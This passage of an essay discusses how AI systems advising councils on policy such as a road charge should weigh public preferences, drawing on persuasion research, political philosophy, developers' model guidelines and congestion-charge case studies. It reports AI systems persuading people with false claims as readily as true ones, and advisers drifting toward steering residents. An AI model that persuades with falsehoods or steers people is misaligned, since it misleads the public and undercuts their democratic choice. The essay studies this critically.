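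Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length at human speed, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study of 19 models that Hackenburg also led, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

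Most of the effect fades. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. So one conversation is unlikely to change someone's outlook permanently. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few people would argue with a political chatbot for 14 minutes without being paid. But a consultation on the road charge might close the day after a conversation, and people who talk to an AI system every week may be persuaded again before the earlier effect has faded.

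### What separates informing from steering?

AI systems can steer people with facts as well as with flattery or threats, which makes steering hard to distinguish from informing. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, told their AI systems to persuade people by providing information. In *Position*, a 2026 paper on using AI to support public deliberation, José Ramón Enríquez, Jiaxin Pei and Alex Pentland say that a system should not distort information or apply pressure towards particular conclusions. That rules out lying, but it is less clear whether it rules out presenting only true facts that favour one side.

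Consent may be what matters. A resident who asks an adviser to make the best case for the charge can't complain that the case was one-sided. But people usually consent to a conversation without knowing how it will affect them. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had all volunteered, and volunteering didn't help them notice false claims. Consent means more when people know what the system is designed to achieve, so an adviser meant to raise support for the charge should say so at the start.

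Another test is whether people later endorse the change. It gives the right answer for the swimmer, who is glad that someone persuaded him to try. But Bob is glad too, because the influence that changed his views also changed the standard by which he judges the change. A stricter test would show Bob how and why the system chose what he saw, then ask whether he still approves. People who had changed their minds for good reasons should mostly still approve. Some people whom a system had manipulated would object, but a thorough convert might not, so the test is better at detecting manipulation than at ruling it out.

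The organisers of America in One Room sought balance by having experts from both parties review the briefing materials. Balance protects people from hearing only what one side wants them to know, but it is a poor rule when the evidence favours one side. Residents who want to know whether their tap water is safe don't need equal space for a false answer. A better test is whether the adviser would have mentioned a fact if it had supported the other side. An auditor can easily check this with an AI adviser by asking it to argue for the charge and then against it, and comparing both cases with the briefing it normally gives. If the normal briefing leaves out one side's strongest points, the adviser is steering residents, even if every sentence is true.

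A final possible test is whether people can change back. By that standard, a 14-minute conversation whose effect mostly fades looks fairly harmless, but it could still decide a vote. Learning does worse on this test than it should. A woman who discovers that the air on her street is dangerous can't go back to not knowing, but nobody has wronged her by telling her. She needs to be able to keep reconsidering, which means she can still find opposing arguments, talk to people the system hasn't influenced, and vote to end the charge if she turns out to dislike it.

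An adviser could pass all four tests when installed and still drift towards steering if its developers kept training it on residents' satisfaction. The council can ask the developers not to reward the system for residents' later approval of a policy it recommended. It can also have someone else conduct the follow-up survey, and ask about journey times, breathing and sleep as well as opinions of the charge, because the adviser could change residents' opinions by talking to them but couldn't shorten their journeys that way.

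## When should an AI system advising on policy defer to stated preferences?

Suppose a council has told residents the facts about a road charge, nobody has steered them, and most still oppose it. An adviser might recommend dropping the charge because residents know best what is good for them, or because they are entitled to refuse it even if they are mistaken about that.

Evidence that residents are mistaken weakens only the argument that they know best. Say that residents are right 60% of the time about whether a transport policy will benefit them, the adviser is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the adviser is right is

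$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

A better forecasting record doesn't give anyone the right to decide, although an adviser that cared only about accuracy should trust its own forecast when it has the better record. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even when the surgeon knows the operation would help.

Residents are entitled to decide even when they are mistaken, but a mistake can affect what they have decided. If a majority rejects a proposal with the wrong price in mind, it has rejected a different proposal, so the council should correct the figure and ask again. A poll also has less authority than a vote, because residents elect councillors to make such decisions and people who answer a pollster haven't agreed to be bound by the result.

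### Who knows best?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a government may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Part of his case is that an ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than any official can, and has more reason to care about them. Mill would let you pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, but only because the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

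The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that Mill had pictured everyone as a middle-aged man with settled desires who knows what will satisfy him. The smokers who wrongly expect to quit don't fit that picture. Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013), arguing that governments should sometimes forbid choices that defeat people's own goals, and should ban cigarettes.

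Mill could answer that officials make systematic mistakes too. His argument supports deferring to Ana about how her walk home feels, but not about what the air does to her lungs, which an epidemiologist knows more about. It also doesn't protect a driver's wish to enter the centre for free, because his car slows other people down and pollutes the air they breathe.

Robert Sugden, who criticised the idea of an "inner rational agent", avoids the question of who knows best. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that economists should show citizens how to widen their opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, and stop advising an imaginary benevolent ruler about people's welfare. A cafeteria customer can then take cake one day and fruit the next without anyone needing to work out which he really prefers.

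This gives a reason to respect choices even when they are inconsistent or unwise. But some people want fewer opportunities, such as those who limit their own phone use. Sugden doubts that such wishes are as common as behavioural economists suppose. His view is also hard to apply to the road charge, which removes the opportunity to drive in for free but creates one to drive in without queuing. To say which is worth more, we would have to ask how much people value each, which means relying on their preferences again.

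### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks people can want one thing for themselves and another for their community. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking students about a ski resort that Disney planned to build in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have enjoyed skiing there and few would ever have hiked there, but almost all opposed the resort. He says he loves his car and hates the bus, yet votes for politicians who promise to tax petrol to pay for public transport.

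Sagoff argues that the students expressed a taste when they said where they would like to ski, and a judgement when they said what should happen to the valley. Adding up what people would pay treats the judgement as another taste.

He may vote as he does simply because he is in a collective trap, like the students on TikTok, and wants less traffic for his own benefit. A collective trap doesn't explain why students opposed the resort, which would have given them something they wanted. A more general objection is that people don't keep the two roles separate. Drivers' votes partly reflect their interests as drivers, and people who call clean air a duty may change their minds when they learn what it costs. Still, an adviser can learn more by asking residents both whether the charge would improve their own lives and whether the city should introduce it.

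In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should choose society's aims, including how to trade one against another, while politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Citizens don't have time to master every policy, but he thinks they are entitled to an equal say in what those policies should achieve. On this view, residents would decide how much cheap driving they would give up for cleaner air, and the AI adviser would work out whether charging drivers was the best way to get it.

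But people often discover their aims by looking at particular means. A resident who puts clean air first may reconsider when she learns that cameras will record every number plate. Experts can also settle questions about aims while appearing to choose only means. For example, a target of cutting traffic by a fifth could be met with fewer office commuters or fewer night cleaners on the road. Christiano's later work relies on parties, unions and other associations having members who understand enough to check the experts. An AI adviser could help those members if they can question it as freely as the council does.

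### Which preferences should count?

Some philosophers would exclude certain preferences before adding them up. John Harsanyi identified a person's good with that person's own preferences, but he excluded those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought utilitarian morality is founded on goodwill towards others and so can't oblige us to help people act on their ill will.

But envy and a complaint about fairness can sound alike. A resident who says that the rich will buy their way out of the traffic may be resentful and may also be right. Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude all preferences about how other people fare, including kind ones, because counting them gives extra weight to the people whom others happen to favour. His rule would discard the pensioner's concern for night cleaners. That is correct when measuring the pensioner's own welfare, but the council still needs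 to hear the argument when it makes policy.

Robert Goodin defends filtering preferences in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He argues that we count people's preferences because we respect people, so we needn't count those that express contempt for others. He also expects citizens to filter some preferences themselves, since anyone arguing in public has to offer reasons that others might accept.

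Software that filtered out malice would do it much less openly. Suppose 5% of 10,000 objections to the charge are malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 450 malicious objections and 950 sincere ones, so about two-thirds of the objections it removed would be sincere. A safer approach is to count everyone's answer and rely on legal rights to stop the council from acting on malice. If an adviser does remove answers, it should publish them with its reasons.

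### When the stakes are high

If welfare is all that matters in the end, even the right to vote must be justified by its effects. Richard Arneson takes this position in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), arguing that democracy is justified only if it produces better results than the alternatives. Someone who agrees could defend overriding a majority when there was clear evidence that its choice would lead to many deaths.

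David Estlund replies in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right doesn't make someone the boss. People can reasonably disagree about who counts as an expert on how to live, so expertise can't by itself justify ruling them. AI advisers add another risk, because a flaw in one used by a thousand councils could lead them all to make the same mistake at once. When residents of a single city misjudge a policy, other cities can learn from the result.

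The most convincing cases for overriding a majority usually involve harm to other people. Few of us think a city may vote to leave lead pipes in one poor district, and that objection rests on the harm to the district's residents rather than on officials knowing better than voters what is good for the voters. Seat-belt laws are a closer test of overriding people for their own good, since they mainly protect the wearer, but elected legislatures passed them. An AI adviser that recommends an unpopular policy doesn't override anybody as long as officials know what the public thinks and feel free to reject the advice. It can therefore disagree with the public more readily than a government can overrule the public.

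### Standards for the adviser's role

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers shouldn't make preferences the target of alignment. They propose that each AI system follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. Preferences would remain useful as information about what people value.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a general-purpose AI assistant on a good human assistant. Good assistants don't assume they know what a person wants, and they don't carry a preference from one setting to another without good reason. When a choice is hard because the options seem incomparable, they help the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. They also refuse to harm others on the person's behalf. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already train AI systems partly in this way, because raters usually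 judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than say what they want for themselves.

Their proposal can also justify rules other than counting everyone equally. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a system that reproduced copyrighted stories. The users may be right about their immediate welfare, but a fair agreement might still give the writers a veto.

People may not agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that developers could use standards people would hypothetically agree on, that groups can often run separate systems, and that agreeing on a few rules is easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. The last point is persuasive. But a city can't set separate road charges for residents who disagree, and hypothetical agreement has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's extrapolated wishes, because residents' actual refusal may not count against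 it.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want the public to have a say in whether to use an AI system at all, and later in which data to collect and what to train the system to achieve. They also want a democratic process, perhaps a council of citizens with expert advice, to decide how much weight each group gets. Because few people understand machine learning, they suggest either deliberation or representation by civil society groups and regulators. Representatives would save residents time, but as with organised campaigns, the council would need to know whom they speak for. The framework is theoretical, and they don't test any particular institution.

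### What two developers ask of their models

AI companies write most of these standards. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it at several stages of training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone plans something legal but very dangerous, Claude may express concern but should accept that the choice is theirs.

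Anthropic also wants Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Anthropic accepts people relying on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. This resembles an informed-preference standard, although the company also appeals to widely shared beliefs about what makes someone a good presence in a person's life, such as being honest and not isolating them from friends.

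On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information in neutral language and keep its opinions to itself, partly because it talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect a whole society. But Anthropic also tells it not to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. If the traffic data clearly show that a councillor is wrong about journey times, Claude should say so.

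These rules treat the council and its residents differently. If the council uses Claude to analyse a consultation, the council gives the instructions. The residents' responses are documents, and Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions inside documents as information. If ten thousand residents wrote "scrap the charge", Claude should therefore treat their letters as evidence of what residents think, not as orders, though it should still care about the residents' wellbeing. The right to make decisions about one's own life doesn't settle whether Claude should defer to residents either, since a charge on everyone's driving affects other people too.

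On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised it around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

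Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets them correct it. An AI policy adviser could do the same with the aims it attributes to a council. Objectivity remains a firm default. Users can ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what they would like to hear.

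OpenAI gives its models less room than Anthropic does to act on their own view of what is good. In a March 2026 post, before the latest revision, OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that its models shouldn't pursue it autonomously because OpenAI values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. The models should follow a chain of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. That protects residents from an adviser with its own plans for them, but a council's bad instructions could still harm them.

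In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Helping people choose for themselves is good advice when one person is comparing job offers, but it is less helpful when residents and their council want different things, because the adviser first has to know whose choice it is.

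Some of the political rules predate the new Spec. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that an earlier version already required models to take an objective point of view and not to help with the targeted manipulation of political views. These rules don't guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI says its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude.

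### The road charge, measured four ways

To see what an adviser could tell a council, take an invented city with 200,000 adults and 40,000 children. The council proposes a £5 daily charge and would spend the revenue on buses. The adviser has a poll, estimates of what people would pay to have the whole package (negative if they would pay to avoid it), and estimates of how it would change their life satisfaction:

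| Group | Adults | Support the charge | Value to each adult per year | Change in life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-off drivers | 30,000 | 50% | +£400 | +0.01 |
| Other drivers | 50,000 | 10% | −£200 | −0.04 |
| Non-drivers | 120,000 | 50% | +£50 | +0.01 |

Health researchers also expect 500 fewer asthma attacks a year among children. Across the whole city, the results are:

| Measure | Result | For or against the charge? |
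|---|---|---|
| Poll | 40% support, 60% oppose | Against |
| Willingness to pay | +£8 million a year | For |
| Life satisfaction | −500 WELLBYs a year | Against |
| Children's health | 500 fewer asthma attacks a year | For |

The conflict between the poll and willingness to pay is partly about facts. Half of the non-drivers oppose a charge that would benefit them. Suppose interviews show that 20,000 of these 60,000 people wrongly think they would have to pay it. If the council corrected this and they all changed their minds, support would rise to 50%. The other 40,000 object because of the night cleaners, as the pensioner does. They aren't mistaken about their own interests, so facts about those interests won't persuade them. Running a night bus or exempting night workers might, and if half of them changed their minds, support would reach 60%.

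Willingness to pay and life satisfaction conflict mainly over distribution. Well-off drivers would pay a lot to avoid queues, partly because they have a lot of money. They and the non-drivers together gain £18 million, while the other drivers lose £10 million. If a pound lost by the other drivers counts for more than 1.8 times as much as a pound gained by anyone else, the total is negative.

The British Treasury's guidance has used a formula for such weights:

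$$\text{weight} = \left(\frac{\text{typical income}}{\text{group's income}}\right)^{1.3}$$

A group with 64% of the typical income gets a weight of about 1.8. So the charge fails if the other drivers earn less than 64% of the typical income and everyone else gets a weight of 1. If the well-off drivers' gains got a lower weight, the charge would fail even if the other drivers earned somewhat more than that.

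The life-satisfaction result also depends on uncertain facts. If non-drivers gained 0.02 points each instead of 0.01, a difference few surveys could detect, the total would change from −500 to +700 WELLBYs. So the adviser shouldn't present −500 as a finding that the charge lowers total life satisfaction in the city.

The conflict over children's health is about aims. If we accept the figure of 500 WELLBYs lost, the charge is worthwhile only if preventing one asthma attack is worth at least one WELLBY, or £13,000 at the Treasury's price. That may be too much for a mild attack and too little for one that puts a child in intensive care. Better data on severity would help, but someone would still have to decide how much adults should give up to protect children, who didn't take part in the poll.

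### Cities that tried a charge

Stockholm tried a congestion charge from January to July 2006. The mayor had promised not to introduce one, and only about a third of residents supported it shortly before the trial. Traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth. In a referendum that September, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, and it returned permanently in 2007. By 2011, support was around 70%.

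Other cities held votes before residents had tried a congestion charge. In Edinburgh in 2005, 74% voted against one, and in Greater Manchester in 2008, 79% did. Neither introduced it. We can't know whether their residents would have changed their minds, but opposition before a trial seems to be a poor guide to opinion after it.

Support for Stockholm's congestion charge rose after the city introduced it, perhaps because residents learned that it was good for them. Emilia Simeonova and colleagues found in *Congestion Pricing, Air Pollution and Children's Health* (2021) that the charge reduced air pollution by 5% to 15% and that acute asthma attacks among young children gradually fell. But people may also come to accept whatever already exists. Support also rose in Gothenburg, which introduced a charge in 2013. Maria Börjesson, Jonas Eliasson and Carl Hamilton surveyed residents there before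 and after for *Why Experience Changes Attitudes to Congestion Pricing* (2016). They found that changes in people's self-interest or in their beliefs about the charge's effects couldn't explain the rise, and attributed it mostly to a preference for the status quo. If they are right, growing support is weak evidence of growing welfare, much like the contentment of people who have adapted to having little.

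The outcome in Stockholm also depended on whose votes counted. Several surrounding municipalities held their own referendums, in which most voters opposed the charge, but the city's result prevailed. In Gothenburg, 57% voted against the charge in an advisory referendum in 2014, and politicians kept it anyway because it was paying for transport projects. If residents are entitled to decide, that is much harder to defend than imposing a temporary charge and then holding a vote, as Stockholm's politicians did.

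New York began charging most cars $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025. A month earlier, a Siena College poll had found that more than half of the city's voters opposed the plan and about a third supported it. In March, 42% wanted to keep the charge and 35% wanted to end it. Opinion moved in the same direction as in Stockholm, but the first New York poll asked about a plan and the second about ending an existing charge. President Trump was also trying to end the charge by then, and some New Yorkers' answers may have reflected their views of him.

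### Five conditions for deference

These cases suggest several conditions under which an adviser should be readier to defer:

1. The matter mainly concerns the people who are answering.
2. They have experienced the options.
3. Their answers are stable over time and when the wording changes.
4. The policy is easy to reverse.
5. It doesn't harm people whom nobody asked.

Preferences are better evidence of welfare when they are stable and based on experience, but people don't lose their right to decide because they lack experience or change their minds. Harm to others limits that right, however well people know their own interests. When a policy is easy to reverse, deferring to a mistaken preference does less harm, but so does running a trial that most people oppose. Choices about the road charge affect other people, opinions about it are unstable, and before a trial people have no experience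 of it, but the charge is fairly easy to reverse. That is a good case for holding a trial followed by a vote, as Stockholm did, ideally with a promise from the start that the vote will be binding.

A ban on social media for children is different because most of its supporters are not the people it restricts. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. In a 2024 YouGov poll, 77% of Australians supported the ban. Adults' support reflects a view about how children should live, so it is poor evidence of what children would enjoy. Mill's defence of liberty covered only adults, and parents and legislatures have authority over children. But that authority exists for children's benefit, so the ban is justified only if it is likely to help them, however many adults support it.

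Fifteen-year-olds know what social media is like, but few have spent a year with their friends off it too. An adviser should therefore ask them about a ban for everyone as well as about quitting alone, since the two answers can differ. It should also look for the children who could lose most from a ban, such as a gay teenager who knows no other gay people in his town. Even if Parliament later repeals the law, a child can't relive the years from 13 to 15. These points favour listening closely to children and measuring their welfare independently, then leaving the decision to elected politicians.

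A sugar tax meets the first condition better, because adults bear most of the consequences of what they drink. They have plenty of experience with soft drinks, but not with the diabetes that might follow decades later. Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky estimated in *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2019) that Americans would consume about a third less of these drinks if they knew as much about nutrition as experts do and had no self-control problems. Like Bartels's estimate of informed voting, this estimate may fail to account for other differences between experts and everyone else.

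Even if the estimate is right, people may be entitled to drink what they like. A tax respects that more than a ban does, because it leaves the choice open at a higher price. Mill opposed taxing alcohol merely to make it harder to get, but he accepted taxing it for revenue, because he thought the state has to tax something and should start with the things people can best do without.

Britain's levy on sugary drinks, introduced in 2018, worked largely by leading manufacturers to change their recipes. Nina Rogers and colleagues (2023) found that obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was 8% lower than earlier trends would have predicted, but found no such change among boys. Children don't vote on taxes, so the result for girls is a better argument for the levy than any appeal to adults' mistakes. The burden fell partly on people who liked the old recipes. Some fans of the Scottish drink Irn-Bru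 stockpiled it before its makers halved the sugar. On Sugden's view, they lost an opportunity regardless of the effect on their health.

A tax is also easy to reverse. Cook County in Illinois, which includes Chicago, repealed its tax on sweetened drinks within months, after strong public opposition. An adviser could reasonably have told the county that the tax would improve health and that voters were entitled to reject it. The adviser would have been wrong to claim that the repeal showed the tax was bad for voters.

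### One recommendation or several measures?

In the invented city, an adviser relying on willingness to pay would recommend the charge if it gave the poorer drivers' losses a weight of 1.7, and oppose it at 1.9. If the council asks only whether to introduce the charge, and has not chosen that weight itself, the adviser makes a political decision for it. A single recommendation is still quick to read, and everyone can see afterwards whether it was good advice.

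The adviser could instead report all four measures and leave the choice to the councillors. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes experts who argue for one option from those who, like this adviser, clarify the range of options. Reporting all four fits the political reticence that Anthropic asks of Claude, and it leaves the decision with people whom residents can vote out. However, councillors can then quote whichever number suits them. The adviser also still has some influence on the result, because it chooses what to measure and what to put first. If it had left out children's asthma, readers of the other three results would not have known that anything was missing.

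Officials don't necessarily follow whatever a machine recommends. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, describes experiments in the Netherlands that found no general tendency to follow an algorithm more than a human expert. But those algorithms gave simple scores. A system that can give arguments for its recommendations is likely to have more influence, given how easily AI systems out-persuaded trained debaters.

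The adviser would do better to give a conditional recommendation. It could tell the council that the charge would prevent about 500 asthma attacks a year and cost 50,000 drivers about £200 each, that most residents oppose it, and that a third of the non-drivers who oppose it wrongly think they would have to pay. It could add that, measured by willingness to pay, the charge is worthwhile unless the poorer drivers' losses count for more than 1.8 times as much as other people's gains. A discount for those drivers and a night bus would answer the most serious objections, and a trial followed by a vote would let residents judge from experience.

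Once the councillors say how much weight they give to the poorer drivers and to children's health, the adviser can use those weights to recommend a single option. It should also recommend a single option when there is little to weigh, such as when a cheap repair would stop the water supply from making people ill. The council should publish the adviser's full report on the road charge with its own decision, so that residents who lose money or time can see which measures the council set aside and ask their councillors why.
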